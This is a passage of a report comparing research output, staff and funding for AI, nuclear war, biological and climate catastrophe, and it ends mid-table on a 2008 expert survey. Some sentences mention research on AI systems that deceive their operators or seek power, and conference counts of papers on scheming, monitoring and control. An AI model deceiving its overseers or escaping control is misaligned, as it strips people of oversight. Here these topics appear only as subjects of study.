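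Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. Baum also ranks first in *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, a list compiled from TERRA's data. Baum and Denkenberger both commented on drafts of the review by Jehn and colleagues. Many of the leading authors work at ALLFED, CSER or the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, or used to work at the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAlex mostly records universities and not the institutes within them, so Jehn and colleagues could not count each institute's papers directly.

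This concentration varies by subject, which affects comparisons between hazards. A small group of people wrote most of the papers in the foundations and food security clusters, while the AI cluster has a wider range of authors. Counting people instead of papers would therefore put AI further ahead of food security. A small institute that published heavily for a few years could also change the apparent size of a subject like emergency food, but would have much less effect on AI.

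AI is also prominent in the citations. The researchers name three works as the most prominent in the dataset: Bostrom's 2002 article, the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book comparing the hazards. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of them. Both critics and supporters cite a famous book, so its citation count is better evidence of how widely people discuss AI risk than of how many worry about it.

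### What the search missed

Roughly half of the 3,437 documents were not connected to the main network. Most shared too few references with it, and some had wrong or missing reference lists in OpenAlex. Jehn and colleagues reviewed these documents by hand and described the important ones separately. Most of the relevant ones, including many books, belonged in the foundations cluster, so that cluster is larger than it appears.

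The unconnected half also includes some well-known work on AI, such as a report in which Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5%, and Hadshar's review of the evidence that AI systems might seek power. The hand search recovered this work for the discussion, but the counts do not include it.

OpenAlex also covers little of what researchers post online. Much of the technical work on the safety of very capable AI appears on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers share and discuss ideas. Kirchner and colleagues, who collected such work from many sources in 2022, found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic outlets. Jehn and colleagues think this gap in coverage may be especially large for AI, though research on other global risks also appears on forums and blogs. They would like more of this research to go to journals or preprint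 servers, where others can find and evaluate it.

The dataset understates the amount of writing on both AI catastrophe and nuclear war. It misses AI work because researchers who use the labels often publish in places OpenAlex does not index, and it misses nuclear work because scholars in that field publish in journals without using the labels. The dataset doesn't show which omission is larger, so it isn't a sound basis for calculating a ratio between the two.

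The choice of search phrase could also change the ranking. Jehn and colleagues recommend that scholars call the field the study of global catastrophic risk, because "existential risk" has too many other meanings. But most papers in the AI cluster use "existential risk". Searching only for the recommended phrase would return fewer irrelevant papers, but it could also miss many of the AI papers and make AI look like a smaller part of the field.

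The data end on 3 July 2024, a year before the review came out. The researchers have published their code and exact query, so anyone can rerun the search to see whether AI's share has grown, although someone would still have to read the new clusters and decide which ones belong.

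## The separate literatures on each hazard

Most research on AI safety, nuclear weapons, disease and the climate falls outside the labelled literature, so counting it requires searching each field using that field's own terms. The totals are far larger than for the labelled literature, but only part of each field is about catastrophe, and few people have measured that share.

### A broad count of AI safety papers

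The largest count for AI comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies. Its staff define AI safety research as work that helps AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes research on keeping AI systems under human control and aligning them with human values, as well as research on fairness, explainability (showing why a system gave a particular answer) and robustness to unfamiliar or malicious inputs. A paper on gender bias in a hiring program would count the same as one on AI systems that deceive their operators.

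In other respects the definition is narrow. It excludes research agendas, polls of researchers and most work on privacy. It also excludes indirect effects, such as how AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. Many papers about AI catastrophe by philosophers and policy scholars probably fall outside it, so the AI cluster in the labelled literature is not simply a small subset of the papers the observatory counts.

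There were too many AI papers to read, so the staff trained a classifier to apply the definition. They labelled a sample of articles by hand and wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, for spotting safety papers. They used the rules with a precision of at least 74% to roughly label a larger set of articles. They then trained the classifier on those rough labels, tested it on a separate set and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database. The 74% applies to individual rules, not the classifier, which the observatory warns sometimes produces false positives.

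| Years | AI safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 1.2 million | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | | 2% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | About 1.8 million | 3% |

All the figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory. For the first period, the safety figures are from *The state of global AI safety research*, and the total for all AI articles is from its companion piece, *The state of global AI research*. The second row is from *Still a drop in the bucket*. The third is estimated from the country tables in the latest release, which list 11,829 safety articles with American authors (21% of all safety articles) and 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors (25% of all AI articles). These shares imply totals of about 56,000 safety articles and 1.8 million AI articles.

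The rise from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks, since 30,000 is already 2.5% of 1.2 million. The observatory also improved its database between releases, as it explains in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so the three rows are not strictly comparable. Growth measured within a single release is more reliable. Annual output of safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole a little more than doubled. The latest release also includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and about 23,000 on self-driving and other autonomous systems, so AI safety, broadly defined, is a medium-sized subject within AI.

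Nobody has worked out how many of the 56,000 articles concern catastrophe. When the observatory's staff looked for prominent and fast-growing groups of safety papers, they found work on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Some of this work could help prevent a catastrophe, but most of it deals with faults in systems that people already use. Most of the labelled literature comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, whereas the observatory found American authors on 21% of safety articles and British authors on 4%, though its data on nationality are incomplete.

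In *AI Risk Management*, Bernardelli and Giudici (2025) used a narrower search, looking in Scopus for "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk" in titles and keywords. They found 129 documents, 53 of them from 2024. The observatory's total is more than 400 times as large. The smaller set also mixes work on catastrophe with work on other subjects. It includes a review of dangers from AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and a risk model for financial firms that borrows from banking regulation.

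### Safety papers at the main conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences. In 2026 a team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety, meaning misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems; reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Much of what the observatory counts as safety therefore falls outside this study's safety class.

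| Conference year | Safety share | Safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |
| All years | 4.2% | 2,328 | 55,794 |

The share grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but that figure depends on a count of only nine papers in 2019. If the model had found two more that year, the increase would have been about 20-fold. Between 2022, when there were 48 papers, and 2026, the share grew more than eightfold. Easier acceptance doesn't explain the growth, because the conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout.

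Some of the increase may reflect safety becoming a fashionable label. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so the count would rise if researchers began to describe ordinary reliability work as safety, even if the research itself stayed the same. The team concedes that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and has published the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that others can check it.

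For 2019 to 2024, the years both counts cover, the conference total is 585 papers, about a hundredth of the observatory's. The totals differ mainly because the observatory searched more literature. It covered about 58 times as many papers as the three conferences accepted, but its safety share was only about 1.6 times as high (3% against 1.9%). The choice of definition may matter more than it appears from these shares, since work on advanced AI is probably more common at these conferences than in AI research generally.

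| Subfield | Papers | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Work out what happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Train models to act as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Help models withstand inputs designed to fool them |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attack models to find their weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | Block harmful requests and answers |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Help people supervise systems whose work is hard to check |
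| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Test whether models could assist with serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watch models for signs of bad behaviour |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Study models that mislead people |
| Control | 9 | Limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do |
| Biorisk | 3 | Study how AI could add to biological dangers |
| Six others | 113 | Various, including policy and systems of many AI agents |

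The four subfields closest to catastrophe, which are dangerous capabilities, scheming, control and biorisk, have 101 papers, or about 4% of the total. This share isn't an estimate of the work on catastrophe, because many people study interpretability out of fear of losing control of AI, while a red-teaming paper may only be about rude answers. The team wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but found that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes disagree. TERRA's volunteers also had trouble agreeing on which papers were about catastrophe.

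Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder that specialises in AI safety. In 2026 the team found such links for 150 of the 954 papers whose full text it could check (about 16%), though it probably missed some. The specialists publish more each year, but most of the growth in safety papers comes from other researchers, whose reasons for working on safety may have little to do with extinction.

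### AI safety work outside journals and conferences

The conference count omits rejected papers and anything that researchers never submitted, such as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The team thinks this omitted work makes up a large part of AI safety research, which is consistent with what Kirchner and colleagues found in 2022.

This affects some subfields more than others. Control has nine papers in eight years of conferences, and "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately build a model with a dangerous flaw to study it, has five. Both subjects are new, and a count of conference papers cannot show whether there is little work on them anywhere or whether researchers post their results online instead of waiting for a conference.

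Publication counts also miss research that companies keep private. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns in its documentation that military and commercial researchers may never publish their work, and that nobody knows how much of this research exists. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* made a similar point about the observatory's first results, noting that not all safety research is published. The companies that build the most advanced AI do publish some of their safety research. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51.

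### Nuclear research since the Cold War

Nobody seems to have counted the whole literature on nuclear war. Political scientists, physicists, historians, doctors and lawyers contribute to it, and each published count covers one part.

In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of what people believe, feel, know and do about these weapons. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in January 2024 and found 18,505 articles after removing duplicates, of which only 256 (1.4%) were suitable. Some of the rest were still relevant to nuclear war, since a study of missile defence would be excluded if it didn't examine people's responses. The 18,505 is therefore a rough, unscreened count of writing on nuclear weapons, while the 256 is a reliable count of one small speciality.

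Even that speciality was hard to define. When two of the researchers first screened the same 180 articles, they disagreed too often to continue and had to rewrite the criteria.

Most of the 256 articles appeared either around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* describes almost no psychological research on nuclear risk between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s. Kause and colleagues suggest that researchers respond to political events after a delay and do not build steadily on earlier work. Of the 483 authors, 84% wrote only one of the articles.

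Output has recovered since the gap, but the subject changed during it, and the newer articles are less directly about catastrophe. Articles from the end of the Cold War were often about the fear of nuclear war, especially among children and teenagers. Recent ones are more often about whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons, or why people support a particular nuclear policy.

Research on nuclear proliferation, the spread of the weapons to more countries, may have declined even more sharply. Elsevier, the publisher that runs Scopus, gave Times Higher Education figures showing that publications with proliferation as a key topic fell 84%, from 322 in 2012 to 52 in 2016. A change in how Elsevier assigns topics could explain part of such a steep drop, although the drop does fall within the quiet period that the psychologists describe.

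### The small field of nuclear winter

Nuclear winter research deals much more directly with global catastrophe. To estimate the cooling, researchers start with a scenario that sets the number of weapons and their targets. They calculate how much would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high the smoke would rise. They then use a climate model to estimate how the smoke would spread, how much sunlight it would block and how far temperatures would fall.

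In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) tried to collect every study up to 2020 that traced smoke from nuclear war to its effects on the climate, along with selected policy papers. The first full study, published in 1983 by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two others, estimated that land temperatures would fall to about −20 °C a month after a 5,000-megaton war. More than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia produced eleven more studies over the next eight years. Publications peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987 and almost stopped between 1994 and 2006.

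The field revived in 2007, when a study predicted that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by an average of 1.25 °C for several years. Scouras and colleagues discuss about ten climate papers from 2007 to 2020. Only two studies from this period model the worst case, a war as large as those researchers considered in the 1980s. The renewed interest was mostly in smaller wars, which researchers considered more plausible.

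A small group did most of this work. Alan Robock (2021) named about ten collaborators in a presentation, among them Toon, Turco and Georgiy Stenchikov. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023), a history by Robock and colleagues, reports that in 1983 Stenchikov and a Soviet colleague, Vladimir Aleksandrov, became the first to study nuclear winter with a three-dimensional climate model. The field's revival was largely due to people who had worked in it in the 1980s. It began when Toon and Turco approached Robock, who had also published on nuclear winter in that decade, at a scientific meeting and proposed a study of two newer nuclear powers, as Kurtulik recounts in an article for Rutgers University.

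In a field this small, a single dissenting paper matters. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the same war between India and Pakistan, and none of its simulations produced a nuclear winter. Robock and his colleagues objected that the simulated fire was unlike one in a dense city. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then found more cooling than the Los Alamos team had, but for a shorter time than Robock's group had predicted. A larger field would have more independent teams to test who is right. A paper count should include the sceptical result, because it also came from studying a possible catastrophe.

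Governments have started to take some interest again. The US Congress held several hearings on nuclear winter in the 1980s but none on the newer studies. But in a defence act for 2021, it ordered the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how a nuclear war would affect the weather, farming and ecosystems. Robock's group presented its work at sessions of that study in February and June 2023, according to Rutgers University, and the study was still under way when Scouras and colleagues wrote. They took the order as a sign of concern among a few members of Congress rather than Congress as a whole.

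In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority to set up a scientific study of its own, the first by the UN since the 1980s. Official studies like these add little to a paper count, because a report that occupies a panel of experts for years still counts as one publication. The count would also leave out classified studies, although Scouras and colleagues, who did not search for any, know of no important ones on nuclear winter.

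### Biosecurity and the effect of outbreaks

In 2017 health security researchers introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risk" for a biological disaster too large for governments to control. The term covers exactly the biological risks relevant to this comparison, but nobody appears to have published a count of the papers that use it. Researchers have instead counted papers on biosecurity and biosafety, terms that cover bioterrorism and laboratory accidents but also topics such as keeping pests off farms.

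The number of articles found depends heavily on the search. An automated search for "biosecurity" returned 494 scholarly articles from 1986 to 1990 and 27,400 from 2016 to 2020. A Chinese study of research trends, *基于文献计量的生物安全研究趋势及热点评估*, found 13,108 articles on biosecurity in the Science Citation Index, a selective catalogue of journals, between 2004 and 2024. *Laboratory biosafety*, a review of that subject alone, found 1,209 articles between 2000 and 2022.

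*Global trends in bioterrorism and biosecurity research publications (1997–2025)* (Mulakoli, Gesaka and Mbataru, 2026) describes output as "highly event-driven" and concentrated in high-income countries. The Chinese study, however, ranked China first, with 36% of the articles. It used a different catalogue and different search terms, so the two studies may not cover the same field.

There is more agreement about the influence of events. The number of articles on laboratory biosafety rose after the anthrax letters of 2001, SARS in 2003, the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19. It peaked in 2021 at 174 articles, about one in seven of those published over 23 years. COVID-19 had a similar effect on the labelled literature.

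The growth in biosecurity papers is weak evidence of attention to catastrophe, because researchers were responding to outbreaks that had already happened, and most of those were nowhere near global catastrophes. The anthrax letters, for example, killed five people. An engineered pandemic on the scale that worries specialists has never occurred, so it cannot prompt a wave of papers in the same way. COVID-19 may have led some researchers to study worse possibilities, but the publication totals do not show how many.

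### High warming inside climate research

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared how often scientists discuss a given amount of warming with how likely it is, because a count of all climate papers would reveal little about attention to the worst outcomes. The researchers used software to count every temperature in the main and special reports from 2013 to 2019 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. They took the probabilities from estimates by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman for different concentrations of carbon dioxide.

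At 700 parts per million, warming of at least 3 °C has about a two-in-three chance but accounted for just over 10% of mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more has a 10% chance at that concentration and accounted for less than 1%. Over half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C, partly because governments had asked the IPCC for a special report on that figure.

The gap between mentions and probabilities depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit. Jehn and colleagues found that the two roughly matched at 450 parts per million, or at 550 if they excluded the special report. They cite an estimate that the world would reach 550 if governments carried out their stated policies and plans. If governments do so, and if the special report was a one-off, the mismatch would be much smaller than at 700. The researchers still thought that high warming received too little coverage at 550.

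False positives bias the result the other way, because many mentions of high temperatures were not about global warming. One IPCC volume from 2014 mentions 8 °C only three times, once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the best temperature for salmon.

*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, extended the count to all IPCC reports up to April 2022. The first four assessments gave roughly equal coverage to warming above and below 2 °C. In the sixth, only 14% of temperature mentions were of warming above 2 °C. The researchers also checked a sample of 60 mentions for each temperature. Up to 4 °C, 70% to 90% of the mentions referred to a change in the global average, but above 4 °C only 10% to 40% did.

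They attribute the shift mainly to the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments set targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C. Readers who commented on an online copy of the paper accepted this explanation but disputed the conclusion. One argued that the IPCC mentions the targets often because they are targets, while most studies of climate effects still assume a high-emissions scenario with about 4.3 °C of warming. Jehn replied that mentions of this scenario had increased by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, a much smaller change than the one in temperatures.

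That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If scientists write about the high scenario as often as before, they are still studying high warming, even if the reports mention fewer high temperatures. But a study of coral reefs or shorelines at 4.3 °C may contain nothing about famine, war or the collapse of states, the outcomes that would make warming a global catastrophe. Counting mentions of the scenario would therefore overstate attention to the worst case, though counting mentions of high temperatures may understate it.

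Researchers could use the same method for any hazard that has a scale of severity. They could count nuclear war studies by the number of weapons exploded and pandemic studies by the number of deaths. The method is harder to apply to AI because AI researchers have no common measure like degrees of warming and seldom give an expected death toll in technical papers.

### The three counts side by side

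| Hazard | Labelled literature | Whole literature | Part about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Largest hazard cluster, about 40 papers in 2023 | About 56,000 articles, 2019–2024 (broad definition), or 2,328 conference papers, 2019–2026 (narrow definition) | |
| Nuclear war | No cluster, only a few papers | 18,505 unscreened search results, to January 2024 | About 20 climate modelling papers, 1983–2020 |
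| Pandemics and biosecurity | One cluster, mostly loose uses of the label | 13,108 biosecurity articles, 2004–2024 | |
| Climate change | Second-largest hazard cluster | | Just over 10% of temperatures in IPCC reports, 2013–2019, are 3 °C or more |

The labelled literature has many more papers on AI than on nuclear war. In the whole literature, which has more depends on the definition of AI safety. AI has three times as many papers as nuclear weapons under the observatory's definition, and all of the AI papers were published within six years. Under the conference team's narrower definition, nuclear weapons have about eight times as many papers as AI. Both ratios are rough, because the nuclear total includes papers that merely matched the search terms and the conference total leaves out every journal. AI is gaining quickly even under the narrower definition. The three conferences accepted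 744 safety papers in 2025 alone, while the nuclear total built up over decades.

The last column can't show which hazard has more papers, because it has a figure for nuclear war and none for AI. The 20 or so nuclear war papers cover only the climate models and omit, for example, studies of how a war might start or how many people would starve. For AI, the best substitute is the labelled cluster, where most papers concern existential risk. It gains more papers in a typical year than nuclear winter modellers produced in four decades. But many of those AI papers are arguments about whether a catastrophe could happen, whereas each nuclear winter paper reports calculations of the physical effects of a specified war. A count of only such calculations might well put nuclear war first.

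## People and money

Much of the work on global risks never becomes a paper. The US government spends more than $2 billion a year on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and the materials for making them. *Cutting Nuclear Nonproliferation Funding Will Undermine U.S. National Security* (Hinderstein, 2025) describes what the money buys, from monitoring tools for international inspectors to teams that could disarm a terrorist's bomb. A search of journals would miss most of this work, along with classified studies and the safety research that AI companies do not publish.

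Counts of staff and budgets can include such work, but most figures come from people who work in these fields or raise money for them. The totals also depend heavily on which jobs and budgets count as reducing the risk.

### The AI safety headcount

The most detailed headcount for AI is by Stephen McAleese, who estimated in 2022 that the equivalent of 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* raised the estimates to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff.

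McAleese searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and listed 67 active technical ones with an estimated 604 staff and 49 non-technical ones with an estimated 500. For each organisation, McAleese looked at its team page, its people on LinkedIn and its research, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff. Where only some of the staff worked on safety, McAleese guessed the fraction too.

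The totals nearly tripled in three years, partly because the later count covers a longer list of organisations. McAleese also fitted a growth curve to the new data and found that technical staff grew 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the data count each organisation's 2025 staff in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. Google Scholar provides a rough independent check. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest there rose from 45 to more than 300, so at least the growth in policy work is real.

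Critics mostly questioned the counts for companies. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese had included only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and conceded that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. Another reader noticed that McAleese's second post gave higher figures for past years than the first. The reader calculated that if the 2025 figures need a similar correction, the true number of technical staff is 1.5 to 2 times the reported figure.

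The count of university researchers is also incomplete. A technical safety researcher in academia objected that McAleese had really counted the staff of AI safety organisations, leaving out many people who work on the subject without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed. The reference page *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks when company and university researchers are included.

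The lists also overcount in some ways. The non-technical list gives 25 staff to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI. The technical list also covers jailbreaks and robustness, so the figure of 1,100 is best read as a low estimate of the number of people working on AI safety in a fairly broad sense, not on catastrophe specifically.

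No comparable count for 2026 appears to exist, and the 2025 total is probably out of date. Nuclear policy has no such headcount for any year. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, describes a decline in the universities, think tanks, charities and government offices that employ nuclear specialists, but without a count of the specialists who remain, the size of the field cannot be compared with the figure of 1,100 people.

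### Grants for AI safety

Money is easier to track because large funders publish many of their grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety and also funds work on biological risks. The table uses its own figures, published in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
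| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

Biosecurity received a little under a fifth as much funding as AI in both complete years, and funding for each roughly doubled in 2025. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by over 50% that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so AI probably received a larger share.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, which is a funding platform. Their donations total about $566 million for 2025 and are expected to total about $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses. Some money is counted twice, because one funder's grant can pay for another's grants. The 2025 total also includes $85 million from a Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks in general.

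The figures for 2026 are even less certain. Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but the foundation had not published a list of these grants by November. Its "AI resilience" programme also covers defences against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, so some of the money would not count as AI safety funding even under a broad definition.

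The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, favours AI even more heavily. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used the websites of all 89 organisations that the fund recommended that year to assign each to one or two causes. About $29.4 million of the $34 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity, and about $161,000 to all other catastrophic risks, a category that would include nuclear war. The author's impression is that the fund used to support more work on nuclear war and on preparing for catastrophes of any kind, and that advances in AI changed its priorities.

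### Nuclear grants after MacArthur

Private money for nuclear policy has been shrinking for decades. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a count of foundations making grants in international security that fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994, after the Cold War ended. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the two largest remaining funders, announced that it would leave the field too. Its board had concluded that the foundation's goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material by 2025 was no longer realistic.

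The MacArthur Foundation gave roughly $100 million to nuclear work between 2015 and 2020, or about $17 million a year, and spent about $30 million more as it left the field, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put MacArthur's average at $15 million a year, out of about $47 million a year from all private donors.

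Estimates of the remaining funding differ. Toma expected about $42 million a year, because the adviser and grantmaker Longview Philanthropy was starting a nuclear programme of about $10 million a year that would replace most of the lost money. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* put the total at about $30 million, which is roughly what is left after subtracting MacArthur's share without counting any replacement funding. Both estimates come from interested parties. Toma had worked for an association of peace and security funders and was urging donors to give more, and Founders Pledge asks readers to donate to its own fund.

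Even the figures for past grants are inconsistent. Carnegie Corporation reports that the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of grants, recorded $37 million for nuclear issues in 2018. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* (2022), gives $83.7 million for the same year, citing the index's online map. Late additions to the database might explain some of the gap. The question also shows that funding fell to $27.2 million in 2021, when MacArthur was still making its final grants, so MacArthur's exit cannot be the only reason for the decline.

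Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest private funder of nuclear work, gave $8.2 million to twenty organisations in January 2026 (Carnegie Corporation, 2026). It also leads a group of funders that started with $10.2 million to spend over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). The group's first round drew nearly 500 applications. Its members judged more than $68 million worth of proposals promising but funded only $5.4 million (Longview Philanthropy, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*).

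AI safety now receives far more grant money than nuclear work does. Carnegie Corporation says its nuclear programme has awarded a little over $160 million in four decades, not adjusted for inflation. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for a single AI safety organisation, Resolution.

### Biological risks and the hazards nobody has counted

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, has 189 member states and a staff of four. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it has no international organisation to carry it out. It has only the small BWC Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which member states agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three people, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The treaty's annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological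 Weapons Convention*, an introduction to the treaty with membership figures from September 2024.

These official numbers cover only one small office and leave out much of the work on the treaty. The European Union pays for workshops and a fellowship for young scientists. Canada has set aside 4.5 million Canadian dollars over three years to help countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific join the treaty or carry it out, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* (2026). National governments pay the inspectors and police who enforce the ban at home.

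The convention's budget is an even worse guide to spending on pandemics, most of which comes from health ministries, research agencies and armed forces. A laboratory that tracks influenza, or a factory that can switch to a new vaccine, is useful in an ordinary outbreak and might be vital in an engineered pandemic. Counting the whole budget of such facilities would greatly overstate the attention to catastrophe, but excluding it would leave out some of the best protection available. There is no agreed way to divide these budgets, so there is no usable public total to compare with spending on AI safety. Coefficient's grants are a reliable record of one donor's priorities, but not of total spending.

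Climate change has the same difficulty. One reader of McAleese's AI headcount compared it with the number of people who work on climate change, to show how small the AI field was. A commenter objected that the climate figure counted "green jobs" as a government defines them, which are not research jobs. A count of people studying or preparing for extreme warming would be a fairer comparison, but none seems to exist. Supervolcanoes have no usable headcount or budget either.

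### AI against nuclear war, with the boundary moved

AI and nuclear war have enough figures for a rough comparison, but the result depends on whose effort counts. Private donors gave about $566 million to work on AI in 2025. Founders Pledge estimates private donations for work on nuclear war at about $30 million, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Toma's estimate of $42 million lowers the ratio to about 13 to 1, so AI received far more on either estimate.

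Government and company staff add to the total for AI. McAleese's lists include 135 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and 110 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Donations do not pay for these people, so adding them does not count the same effort twice. If each costs $1 million a year, they add $245 million. The $1 million is an invented round figure, far too high for civil servants and possibly too low for some company researchers.

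The US budget for nuclear nonproliferation was $2.396 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| What counts as effort, 2025 | AI | Nuclear war | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private donations | $566 million | $30 million | 19 to 1 for AI |
| Donations, AI safety staff in government and companies, and the US nonproliferation budget | $811 million | $2.43 billion | 3 to 1 for nuclear war |

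The wider boundary reverses the ranking, putting nuclear ahead of AI, even though it includes only one country's nuclear programme. Adding spending by other governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency would widen that lead. Counting more staff at AI companies would narrow it, but at $1 million a person, closing the gap would take about 1,600 more people. That is possible if 80,000 Hours is right that several thousand people work on AI risks.

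Much of the nonproliferation budget also has little to do with a war between countries with large arsenals, the kind that could become a global catastrophe. It pays for work such as securing loose nuclear material and protecting American cities from terrorists. The part labelled "Nonproliferation and Arms Control" received $212 million in 2024, or 8% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The research budget, which is more than three times as large, is also relevant because it helps develop tools for verifying future treaties. Counting only "Nonproliferation and Arms Control" and private donations would therefore be too narrow, though it would put AI ahead again by more than 3 to 1.

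People who believe that deterrence has prevented nuclear war could draw a much wider boundary and count the weapons themselves as risk reduction. The United States budgeted $20.4 billion in 2026 for designing, building and maintaining its warheads, more than eight times its nonproliferation budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. Toma regards private donations as a check on this kind of government spending and would probably not add the two together. Hinderstein supports more money for weapons but thinks that taking it from nonproliferation makes deterrence harder. Congress did this in March 2025, when it moved $185 million from nonproliferation to weapons.

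Nuclear war's 3 to 1 lead over AI may already be almost gone. If AI donors give the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 and the staff figures stay the same, the AI total would be about $2.1 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for nuclear war. Private donors would then have nearly matched the US nonproliferation programme within a year, mostly because of one funder.

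## Surveys that ask experts for probabilities

Papers and budgets show what people do about a risk. To find out how worried people are, researchers can ask them for a probability, such as the chance that nuclear war will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Most of these surveys cover a single hazard. Comparing a survey on AI with one on nuclear war is unreliable, because any difference may come from who answered rather than from the hazards. A direct comparison requires asking the same people about both, which researchers have seldom done.

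### The 2008 Oxford poll

In July 2008, people at a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. For each cause, they gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
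|---|---|---|---|
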